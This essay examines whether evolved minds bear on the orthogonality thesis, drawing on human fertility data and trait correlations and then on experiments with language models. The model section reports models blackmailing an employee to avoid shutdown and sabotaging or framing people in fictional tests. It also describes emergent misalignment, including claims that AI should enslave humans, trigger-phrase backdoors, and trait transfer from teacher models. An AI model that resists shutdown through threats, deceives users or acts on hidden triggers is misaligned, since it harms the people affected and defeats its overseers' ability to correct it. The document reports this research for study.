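The United Nations estimates that women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and have a little over two now. Births fell as countries grew richer, which is surprising if people are trying to leave descendants. In small-scale societies, wealth tends to bring more children, especially to men, according to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*. Among people who depend on markets, the link is often missing or reversed.

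Human sociobiologists, who study social behaviour as a product of natural selection, assumed that people use favourable conditions to spread their genes. But in modern urban societies, people with more wealth, success and measured aptitude had fewer children. In *Social versus reproductive success*, Vining (1986) called this conflict the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. The exception was the generation that had its children between 1935 and 1960, and Vining pointed out that sociobiologists mostly cited that generation.

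Later data have corrected part of this picture. In *Income and fertility*, Kolk used tax records to add up Swedes' incomes over their working lives and found that richer men had more children in every cohort. Among women born in the 1940s, those with little or no income had the most children, but in later cohorts such women had the fewest. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* reports that in Japan, men with degrees were more likely to have children than men without them in every cohort but the oldest.

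So Vining was wrong about the direction of the link for men in at least some rich countries. But the differences are much too small to support the sociobiologists' assumption. In Kolk's data, lifetime income was highest among people with two to four children, and fewer than 1.5% of people had five or more. A rich man who could support twenty children usually stops at two or three. Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, compared the sizes of American families with those expected by chance if everyone had children at the same average rate. White Americans had about twice as many two-child families as expected, which suggests they were following a norm.

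Having fewer children might still lead to more descendants in the long run if parents can do more for each child. But a couple with two children will have more grandchildren than a couple with four only if their children have, on average, more than twice as many children each. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, describe a test of this idea by Goodman and colleagues, who followed several generations of Swedish families. People who limited their families had descendants who did better at school and had higher social status, but they had fewer descendants over the long term.

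### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides explained such behaviour by saying that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". The relevant adaptations are motives that served as proxies for fitness in past conditions. In humans these include sexual desire, attachment to a partner, tenderness towards babies and a wish for standing in the group. Foragers without contraception who followed these motives would have had children whether or not they planned to, so there was little selection for a strong separate desire to have many. Reliable contraception breaks the link between sex and birth, so births fall even though people still feel and act on the same motives.

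If this is right, status should still bring men more of the sex that used to lead to children. Daniel Pérusse tested this on men in Quebec in 1993. Their status did not predict how many children they had, but it strongly predicted how many they would probably have had without contraception, which Pérusse estimated from their sex lives. This fits the theory, though the men reported on their own sex lives, and successful men may exaggerate more.

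Evolutionary psychologists inferred that "counting babies" in modern societies reveals nothing about how the mind evolved. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction in particular environments, thought people might be flexible enough to maximise fitness even in new conditions, and that researchers should check. Stulp and colleagues agree that researchers should check. They argue that the claim that evolved motives do not suit modern life is just an assumption until someone measures births. But they also agree with Tooby and Cosmides that nobody has a general mechanism for maximising fitness, and that people do not plan five generations ahead.

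When people have few children or drink diet soda, their goals diverge from fitness but still come from evolved drives. Someone who uses contraception to enjoy sex, keep a good job and pay for two children's schooling is reasoning carefully to satisfy very old motives.

### The robot's rebellion

What is good for a gene, in the sense of leaving more copies of it, can be bad for the person who carries it. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that humans are the only organisms able to notice this conflict and put their own interests first. The title draws on Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as robots that carry genes into the next generation.

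Stanovich explains how this became possible with an analogy from space exploration. Engineers on Earth can steer a vehicle on the Moon almost directly, but a signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a vehicle there needs general aims and enough intelligence to work out its own moves. Genes influence behaviour with a far longer delay, since they help to build a brain years before it meets a given problem. Some of the responses that result are fast, automatic reactions to particular triggers, like the fear that makes someone jump back from a snake. Stanovich describes these as being on a short leash. Deliberate reasoning is on a long leash, with general aims such as staying safe or getting on with other people. These aims leave room for choices that do the genes no good, such as having no children.

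Stanovich accepts that people can reason their way to goals that are bad for them. An idea may spread because its believers work hard to pass it on, even if it ruins them, as with a creed that persuades young men to blow themselves up. Stanovich therefore wants people to examine the goals they pick up from their culture as well as those they were born with, and to be especially suspicious of beliefs that forbid scrutiny.

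A person has to judge a desire by something, and the obvious candidates are other desires. Stanovich argues that people also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish not to want it, and can try to bring the two into line. This is a realistic picture of how people change their aims, and it makes it hard to believe that reasoning serves whichever drive is strongest. But it does not show that someone's aims as a whole could drift away from evolved drives, because the desires people use to judge their other desires might all be evolved or derived from evolved ones.

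### Monks, mathematicians and battery hens

Some religious celibacy may serve fitness, though it looks like an aim that no evolved drive supplies. In 2022 Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and colleagues studied a Buddhist farming and herding population in western China, where parents sometimes sent a son to a monastery. Men with a brother who was a monk had more children than other men, and grandparents with a monk among their sons had more grandchildren. Their model implied that selection could favour this practice if the parents made the decision, but not if the son did.

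That explanation does not work for the Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in the United States in the early nineteenth century. Whole families joined and gave up having children, and the communities kept going by taking in converts and orphans. There were once several thousand Shakers, and only a handful remain. Members still called one another brother and sister, lived in large households known as families, and had a secure place among people who respected them. Their desires for family and respect, probably as old as sexual desire, had overcome it.

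Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, could not see how it would have given foragers a brain capable of pure mathematics and philosophy when they had no use for either. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, replies that foragers did need this kind of reasoning. Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon recognise an occupied armadillo burrow by the insects around its entrance, fan smoke into it, and find the other entrances by watching where the smoke comes out. On one hunt, a man pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it while his companions listened at the surface for the knot, to find out where to dig. Pinker proposes that people extend such faculties to abstract subjects by metaphor, and by combining ideas much as grammar combines words.

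This better explains how people can do mathematics than why they want to. In 1940 G. H. Hardy, an English mathematician who was proud that his work had no practical use, said that the main motives for research were curiosity, professional pride and ambition. All of these could easily have evolved. But ambition is not always necessary. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down the Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize in 2010. Curiosity may be enough. It presumably evolved because knowing one's surroundings tends to be useful, but it isn't limited to useful subjects.

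Concern for strangers seems to draw on old emotional responses. Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger. The amygdala, a structure important for emotion, responded more strongly to frightened faces in these donors than in other people. Concern for animals can depend less on emotion. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that he had never been especially fond of animals. He argued that if suffering matters in a human, equal suffering matters in a hen. A reader who accepts this argument may work for years to improve the lives of caged hens without finding hens appealing.

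Evolved drives are as active as ever. People in rich countries eat more than is good for them and compete for promotion. Martin Smith and colleagues examined 1,000 wills in British Columbia in 1987 and found that more than nine-tenths of the wealth went to spouses and relatives. Even people who give generously to famine relief usually leave their house to their children.

These cases may show that human aims have moved beyond the evolved drives, or only that people recombine those drives. If recombination means that every new aim gets its motivating force from some older drive, the claim is probably true but almost impossible to refute, since a determined theorist can trace nearly anything to curiosity, status, belonging or sympathy. If it means that people can aim only at the kinds of thing those drives evolved to secure, it is false, since nothing in ancestral life resembled a theorem about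 four-dimensional space or the welfare of hens in a distant shed. Step 3 of the argument against Bostrom, that an evolved mind's intelligence cannot be joined to a different goal, depends on this second, stronger claim.

### Goals that come from other people

Hardly anyone arrives at celibacy or animal rights on their own. But Tooby and colleagues deny that people simply copy the values around them. They think people treat others' values as facts about what will bring reward or punishment, and as hints about what might turn out well by standards they already have.

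Some motives develop against everyone's wishes, but social influence can change even taste, where the case for built-in standards is strong. Small children dislike the burn of chilli pepper. Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller reported in 1980 that children in a Mexican village came to like it between about five and eight, after years of seeing older people eat it by choice. The village's pigs and dogs also ate scraps seasoned with chilli, but developed no comparable liking for it. These findings suggest that social influence can lead people to seek out, for its own sake, something they naturally find unpleasant.

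People also seem to pick up from others how many children they want. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea compared parts of Brazil that began receiving the television network Globo in different years. Most of the women in its soap operas had one child or none. Births fell in places that began to receive the signal, especially among poorer women, and parents there were more likely to name babies after the characters. In *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, Kolk and Barclay (2019) tentatively suggest that high-status groups in Sweden adopted the values behind small families first and everyone else followed.

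Tooby and colleagues could answer that the viewers did not acquire a new final goal. They already wanted comfort and respect, and the programmes showed them a way of life that seemed to offer both. This is plausible for family size, but people can come to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. The psychologist Gordon Allport described a man who first went to sea to earn a living, later became a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea although he no longer needs the wages. Allport called this functional autonomy. A stored-value learner could have such a longing for a while, but the value would fall each time sailing failed to bring what it used to, whereas Allport thought the longing might even grow. His example is only an anecdote, but most people will know of something similar.

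If people can come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it only as a means, then the argument that all values derive from an evolved core explains where their wants began but puts few limits on what they can come to want.

### Does ability predict aims?

If intelligence and goals were closely linked in humans, we would expect cleverer people to want noticeably different things from other people. The largest relevant dataset, in Stanek and Ones's *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (2023), pools results from millions of people. The figures below are average correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement. General mental ability is close to *g*, and fluid ability is another name for fluid intelligence.

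| Trait | General mental ability | Fluid ability |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Industriousness | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Compassion | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Tolerance | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Non-traditional outlook | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Ambition | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate people) | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness overall | −0.01 | −0.04 |

Stanek and Ones, in *Of Anchors & Sails*, count a correlation of about 0.10 as small, 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as large. By that standard, some of the correlations between ability and personality traits are substantial, but people of similar ability can still differ a great deal in these traits. The correlation with compassion is 0.26, which means that if we pick two people at random, the abler one will be the more compassionate about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 63% for interest in ideas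 and about 52% for ambition.

The traits closest to goals also give the least stable results. Compassion and tolerance correlate positively with general mental ability but very slightly negatively with fluid ability. The figure of 0.20 for Machiavellianism comes from only three samples. Project Talent, a huge American survey, probably supplied most of the people behind the compassion figure, and Stanek and Ones (2023) note in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* that some correlations weaken without it. Most of these measures are also questionnaires, and bright people may be better at seeing which answers make a good impression.

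Political attitudes show a similar pattern. Emma Onraet and colleagues combined 67 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of about −0.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing social attitudes. On economic questions, Alexander Jedinger and Axel Burger found in 2022 that abler people were a little more conservative, with a correlation of about 0.07. Such attitudes mix aims with beliefs about what works, so two people who both want the poor to be better off may disagree about taxes.

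Researchers can measure how many children people have without a questionnaire. Kolk and Barclay linked the birth records of 779,146 Swedish men to the intelligence tests they took as conscripts. Men in the lowest of nine ability groups had 1.41 children on average, while those in the groups above the middle had between 1.87 and 1.89. In comparisons between brothers, the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children than men of average ability and the highest group had 0.09 more. Earlier studies had often found that less able people had more children, partly because many counted children too early in people's lives. Abler men start families later, and before the age of 30 the least able men had about twice as many children as the most able.

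Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, found much the same among 953,692 Norwegian men, with little change over three decades of birth cohorts. If every child inherited its father's score exactly, the average would rise by about half an IQ point per generation. But neither study covers women, and research elsewhere has found that women with higher ability tend to have fewer children. Genetic studies in Iceland and Britain also suggest the opposite trend.

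The Swedish registers are weaker evidence about men's aims than they seem. Much of the difference in number of children comes from childlessness among the lowest scorers, many of whom may have wanted children but not found a partner. Above the middle of the range, where finding a partner is presumably less of an obstacle, the number of children barely changes with score. Very able men did not pursue reproductive fitness noticeably more or less than men of average ability.

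Even perfect data on humans would be a poor guide to minds in general. The people in these studies share the same evolved drives and much the same kind of brain, so the data cover only a narrow range of possible minds. Nearly everyone wants to avoid pain and have friends, so these wants vary too little to correlate much with ability in a human sample, even if every intelligent mind must have them. A correlation that does appear may reflect local conditions. If schools that favour able pupils also teach tolerance, ability and tolerance will go together there, and a different kind of schooling might reverse the link.

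Averages are also the wrong measure for Bostrom's thesis, which is about what combinations of ability and aim are possible and does not require them all to be equally common. One brilliant person with a very strange aim would be stronger evidence for the thesis than a correlation of 0.26 between ability and compassion is against it. History includes many brilliant people with unusual aims, but no known case of one whose only final goal was to count grains of sand.

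## Trained artificial systems: the same ability with different goals

Language models let engineers do something close to an experiment that nobody can run on people, which is to raise someone without hunger or a wish for company and see how well they reason. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. It has never needed food and has no relatives, and its predecessors did not compete to reproduce. Yet the best models write software, prove theorems and answer questions about medicine and law.

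Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make the predictions more accurate. Accuracy determines which changes last, as fitness does in evolution, but the finished model need not have predicting text as a goal, just as a hungry person need not want descendants. In post-training, developers change the model's behavior by training it on examples of good answers or by rewarding the answers and actions they prefer.

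A model acquires most of its broad knowledge before post-training, so a developer can train two copies of one pretrained model to behave differently. Post-training now adds more ability than it once did, because developers also use rewards to make models better at tasks such as coding.

### A common factor in benchmark scores

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated 591 models as if they were people sitting an intelligence test with 12 parts, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, law and history. The average correlation between two parts was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the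 variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

The tests account for some of this difference. Several had more than a thousand questions, and models don't get tired, so the scores contained little noise. All 12 tests were also text-only, with no tasks like copying a pattern with blocks.

Other analyses mostly find a dominant factor too, but how much variance it explains depends on the models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half, using a more varied set of benchmarks that includes video, computer use and a factory-building game. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of only 29 models that found several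 correlated factors, including comprehension and reasoning.

A common factor can arise simply because newer models are better at everything. Among children aged three to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks, and then analyzed models from different periods separately. On four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering.

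Krakauer reads the fall as a sign that models are becoming specialised, but the last period contains only four models, and even unrelated scores from so few would usually give a first component that explains more than half the variance. Release dates are less of a problem for Ilić and Gignac's result, since most of their models came out within a few months of one another. Their general factor also correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, so larger models tended to do better across the tests.

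Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce these scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Psychologists face a similar choice over *g*. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, only a little below the 0.79 within categories, which favours the deep world. However, Anthropic's Claude models do better at operating computers, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their overall level would predict, which supports the contingent world. Epoch AI suspects that this pattern reflects Anthropic's priorities, though it is barely statistically significant.

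Pretraining applies one standard of success, how well the model predicts text, to cooking, law and chess. Cosmides and Tooby argued that no single standard could teach a mind to choose both food and mates. Pretraining does not refute them, because people wrote the training text and it reflects their many standards. But pretraining does show that a system can learn a great deal about what counts as good food or a good marriage without a built-in drive for either.

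### Changing conduct after the ability is in place

The benchmark studies measure models' abilities, and other experiments change their goals. The best-documented changes concern a fictional test in which a model, acting as a company's assistant, learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair.

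In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour away. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and scored it on three such tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misconduct after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Amount | Misconduct |
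|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasons for it | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in nearly the same situation as the test hardly helped until the answers explained why the conduct was good. Training it to advise users who faced dilemmas worked as well with a small fraction of the data, even though the model did not face the dilemmas itself. The advice training also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit, whereas training on near-copies of the test did not improve its behaviour in audits of other situations.

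Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the texts were related to blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

All of these figures measure conduct. Showing that ability stayed the same also requires testing ability before and after. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where they had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The best methods reduced all ten while largely preserving general capability. These methods also worked on larger models than the one the agents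 had practised on, and in multi-turn audits.

The agents were looking for methods that kept ability intact, so their success shows that such methods exist but is little evidence of how often changing a system's conduct damages its ability. Even so, this work is as close as engineers have come to the experiment that the argument against Bostrom calls for. According to Step 3, nobody could detach an evolved mind's intelligence from its goals. In these models, researchers changed whether a system tries to deceive people, and the system kept most of its abilities.

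### Narrow training with wide effects

Other experiments point to coupling, because changing one part of a model's behaviour can affect the rest. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies computer code with security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious or alarming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

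The effect almost disappeared when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user, and not just a way of writing code.

Edward Turner and colleagues later produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while more than 99% of the answers were coherent. This coherence shows that the models had not simply broken down, though a model can still write fluently after losing much of its skill in mathematics. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the misalignment.

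In emergent misalignment, a model trained to secretly harm users in one way tends to become hostile in other ways, as a reader would expect of a character in a novel. Some combinations of goals are therefore easier to produce than others. But this does not tie those goals to the model's ability, because training changed them together and the model could still answer questions.

In one variant of their experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present, but almost always answered normally without it. The same parameters, holding the same knowledge, produced both kinds of behavior.

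Models can also pick up traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. Developers often train a new model on answers that an earlier "teacher" model wrote. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated why Google's Gemini sometimes got the date wrong, expressed negative emotions or resorted to blackmail in the fictional company test. The teacher caused much of the blackmail and date confusion. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed these traits, but deleting the same prompts did not.

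Engels and Nanda call this kind of generalisation "spooky" because nobody knows which features of the data carry the trait. A developer who uses a teacher to pass on skill may therefore also pass on some of its behaviour. This links ability and goals in practice, but changing the teacher can break the link, so it seems to come from how developers obtain their data rather than from a limit on which combinations of ability and goals are possible.

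Rewarding success could link ability and goals more closely. A model that ignores an obstacle or an instruction may finish more tasks, so training that rewards finished tasks could make it both more capable and less obedient. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, similar to how the Price equation is used to study natural selection. If ability and disregard for limits often rise together, developers will have to counteract that pressure, though they could still build a capable model that respects its limits.

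Alignment training often has only narrow effects. Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on copies of the company test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

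These findings can both be true if training has wide effects when it changes the kind of character the model presents, and narrow effects when it only adds a response to a familiar situation. The reasons in Kutasov's successful data may have changed the character the model presents. Nobody can yet reliably predict whether training will have wide or narrow effects. Poor generalisation is a problem for the view that goals and intelligence are inseparable. If a model's conduct can change in one context but not in others while its knowledge stays the same, its knowledge does not determine its conduct. Poor generalisation also makes it harder to say that the model has a single set of goals.

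### What a change of goal costs

Training a model to behave differently sometimes reduces its ability, at least on tests. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions in 2022, its scores fell on several benchmarks of reading and translation. They called this loss an alignment tax and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original text prediction into the new training. In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that similar training made small models worse at many tests but improved their two largest models on many of them.

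The loss shrank as models got larger, and practice on the original task largely prevented it. If ability needed its original goal, the loss should have been hard to avoid and larger in more capable models. A more ordinary explanation is that any further training can overwrite some of what a network has learned, and a small network has less spare capacity.

A model's score can also fall while it still has the knowledge being tested. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about chance. Inside the model, signs of harm were interacting with a pattern of activity associated with refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct answer. Weakening that pattern raised accuracy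 to 93%.

The model's tendency to refuse had kept it from using its knowledge, much as habit overrode what the overtrained rats knew about their lever. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that a harmful purpose makes this model ignorant. Any comparison of ability before and after a change of goals could mislead in the same way, since a model may answer badly either because it can't do better or because its training discourages the answer.

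Developers can also separate a model's knowledge on purpose. Anthropic has studied a way to pretrain a model so that knowledge with dangerous uses sits in particular modules, which developers can switch on or off. These are modules in Carruthers's loose sense. They are divided by what the model knows about and don't specify what it should want.

### Preferences in larger models

If ability shaped goals directly, more capable models should have more similar preferences. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported evidence of this similarity in 2025. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving some money or saving a stranger's life, and fitted a number to each outcome for how much the model valued it. The numbers predicted choices more accurately for more capable models, which were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B,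 B to C and C to A. As models became more capable, the values fitted to different models grew more alike.

Greater consistency does not contradict Bostrom's thesis. A chess player who wants to lose also does better by wanting it consistently, and Bostrom's machine for counting sand would have perfectly consistent preferences. The growing similarity between models is more interesting, but these models learned from much the same text, and their developers trained them to be helpful in much the same ways. More capable models may simply have learned more from this shared training. Testing whether capability itself makes models more alike would require equally capable models trained on very different material.

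Critics doubt that the method measures preferences at all. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that answers to such questions change with details of presentation, and that forcing a choice between two options can create an apparent preference in a model that would choose a neutral answer if it could. Whether or not the fitted numbers represent preferences, further training can change them. Mazeika and colleagues changed some by training a model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens.

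### Goals that came with the text

Language models have no evolved drives, but they learned from billions of pages written by people who do. Anthropic has proposed a persona selection model, which explains a language model's behaviour by the kind of character that training selected. On this account, models appear to behave like humans by default, without developers having to work for it. Models learn to reason partly from text about people who fear death, want company and resent insults. They may therefore have acquired copies of these motives along with the ability to reason, which would make them a poor test of whether intelligence could exist without anything like human motives.

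The blackmail results show how hard it is to tell a copied motive from a real one. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the company test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction usually would. In a variant about cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". When a model's behavior depends on the name used, it looks more like the model is playing a part than pursuing a final goal.

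Researchers disagree about whether current models have final goals of their own or only produce the behaviour of characters that do. Ward's test, which counts something as a real goal only if it guides action in a way that isn't tied to any one behaviour, does not settle the question. In some transcripts the model reasoned from its assigned aim of serving American interests to the need to avoid a shutdown, and from there to blackmail. A planner with that aim might reason this way, but so might a good imitation of one.

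If the models have no goals, the experiments still show that broad ability can exist without being tied to any one final goal, but they support Bostrom's thesis less strongly, because it concerns agents that really do pursue their goals. If the models do have goals, researchers have sampled only a small range of possible goals. Developers want helpful and honest assistants, and those who make misaligned models for research get characters that people have already written about, such as the swindler and the tyrant.

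## What evolved minds can show about the orthogonality thesis

Step 4 of the argument against Bostrom treats evolved minds as evidence about intelligence in general. How good that evidence is depends on the claim it is meant to refute, and people use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four claims:

- Possibility: for almost any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist.
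- Ease: building an intelligent agent with one goal is no harder than building one with another, apart from the difficulty of achieving the goal itself.
- Likelihood: the processes that produce intelligent agents are about equally likely to give them any goal.
- Exchange: someone could replace the goal of an existing intelligent agent, and it would pursue the new goal just as well.

Bostrom's thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version that covers only highly intelligent agents. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to work out what it wants. Animals with ordinary goals, however many there are, cannot refute a claim about what could exist. Evolved minds would count against the thesis only if they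 revealed a reason why some combination cannot occur. A single clever creature with a strange goal would support it.

Evolved minds reveal some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A slug cannot want the respect of its peers, because it cannot represent peers or respect. Lincoln Cannon's *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that such exceptions defeat the thesis as Bostrom worded it, since vast numbers of goals are too complex for a given mind and vast numbers of others undermine themselves. Cannon is right about the wording, but these exceptions mostly rule out simple minds with complicated goals. They still allow a highly intelligent mind whose goal is to count grains of sand.

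The claim about ease comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls it the strong form of the thesis. Evolved brains could count against it if they all mixed knowledge and goals so thoroughly that changing one meant rebuilding the other. Even that would be limited evidence, because natural selection can only modify what it already has, while an engineer can start again. For example, every animal that powers its own flight flaps its wings, but engineers have built airliners that fly without flapping.

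The claim about likelihood does not hold for natural selection, which reliably produces creatures that want food and avoid injury. Hardly anyone defends it as a general claim. But according to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possibility and then rely on it as if it made hostile AI likely. The name contributes to this, since many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

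Evolved minds provide the most direct evidence about exchange, because experimenters can change what an animal wants. Rats could apply old knowledge to a new want, both when they stopped working for a food they had come to dislike and when they suddenly wanted salt. If they had failed, that would have been evidence against exchange but not against possibility.

### Survivors are a biased sample

Every intelligent animal we know has survival drives, such as hunger and fear of injury. This is weak evidence that intelligence requires such drives, because natural selection would have produced the same pattern even if intelligence did not require them.

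The binding hypothesis is that intelligence cannot exist without survival drives. The free hypothesis is that it can, and that half of all new intelligent species lack them. Suppose we start out thinking the two equally probable, then examine ten intelligent species and find that all of them have survival drives.

Someone who forgot about natural selection would reason that this result is certain under the binding hypothesis and has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, under the free hypothesis. They would then raise the probability of the binding hypothesis from 50% to 1 / (1 + 1/1,024), or 99.9%.

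But animals that feel no hunger and no fear soon die. Suppose that half of the species with survival drives last long enough for us to study them, compared with one in a thousand of the species without. On the free hypothesis, 1,000 of every 2,000 new species have the drives, and 500 of these last. Of the 1,000 without the drives, only one lasts. So 500 of the 501 surviving species have survival drives, and the chance that all ten species in our sample have them is (500/501)¹⁰, or 98%. Finding the drives in all ten therefore raises the probability of the binding hypothesis from 50% to only 50.5%.

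A hundred species would raise the probability to about 55%, and even that is too high, because related species inherited their drives from shared ancestors and are not independent cases. If no species could last without survival drives, even a million species would leave the probability at exactly 50%. The physicist Arthur Eddington described a similar mistake, in which someone fishes with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

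To avoid this bias, we can look at minds before selection has removed them. Some people are born unable to feel pain because a rare mutation blocks pain signals without lowering intelligence. James Cox and colleagues described a boy in Pakistan who put knives through his arms in street performances and died before he was fourteen after jumping off a roof. A patient known as S.M., who has no working amygdala, scores in the normal range on intelligence tests and was eager to touch the snakes in a pet shop. These cases show that a mind can lose an important survival drive and keep its intelligence, and that such minds tend to be rare for reasons unrelated to how intelligence works. They do not show that intelligence could exist with no evolved drives at all, because these people still feel hunger and care about others.

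Selection also takes time, so people in modern conditions are more informative than a long list of species. Many have few or no children, and selection has had only a few generations to act on that.

### Whether a mind's structure is better evidence

Evidence about how a mind works partly avoids the survivor problem, because selection acts on what an animal does. A planner and a stored-value learner can both find water when thirsty, so survival does not guarantee that an animal has one arrangement rather than the other.

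However, a habit is quicker than a plan and takes less brain tissue, so selection might favour fusing knowledge with goals even if intelligence did not require it. If selection would do so seven times out of ten, finding a fused mind would raise the probability that intelligence requires fusion from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.7), or about 59%. A single capable animal with separable knowledge and goals would show that intelligence does not require fusion.

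The salt-starved rats come close to being that animal, but their knowledge served an appetite that had itself evolved. The survivor problem returns if the hypothesis is that knowledge can serve any evolved drive but no other goal. Animals that spent their effort on useless ends would have left fewer descendants, so we should expect to see few of them whether or not that hypothesis is true.

### Armstrong's case for possibility

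Armstrong argues that anyone who thinks some goal cannot go with high intelligence must also believe that a rich and determined society would fail to build an agent with that goal even in a million years, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce one. The second belief matters here because people can set the pressure themselves. Dog breeders turned part of the wolf's hunting behaviour into an urge to gather sheep, and a collie will herd for hours without eating any of them. The collie still gets hungry, and breeders can work only with existing variation, but the example shows that different selection pressures produce different goals.

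Armstrong also points out that people pursue far more varied goals as means than as ends. Most people would work hard at almost any task if threatened with a gun, and the threat would not change their intelligence. Employees do something similar for wages. He suggests that a designer could put both roles in one system, with a simple part that sets the task and an intelligent part that wants to avoid punishment. The whole system would then pursue whatever goal the simple part had. Evolved minds support the thesis here because they are an example of general planning ability applied to an arbitrary task. But the arrangement depends on the intelligent part being unable to escape the threat, which becomes less plausible as that part becomes more intelligent.

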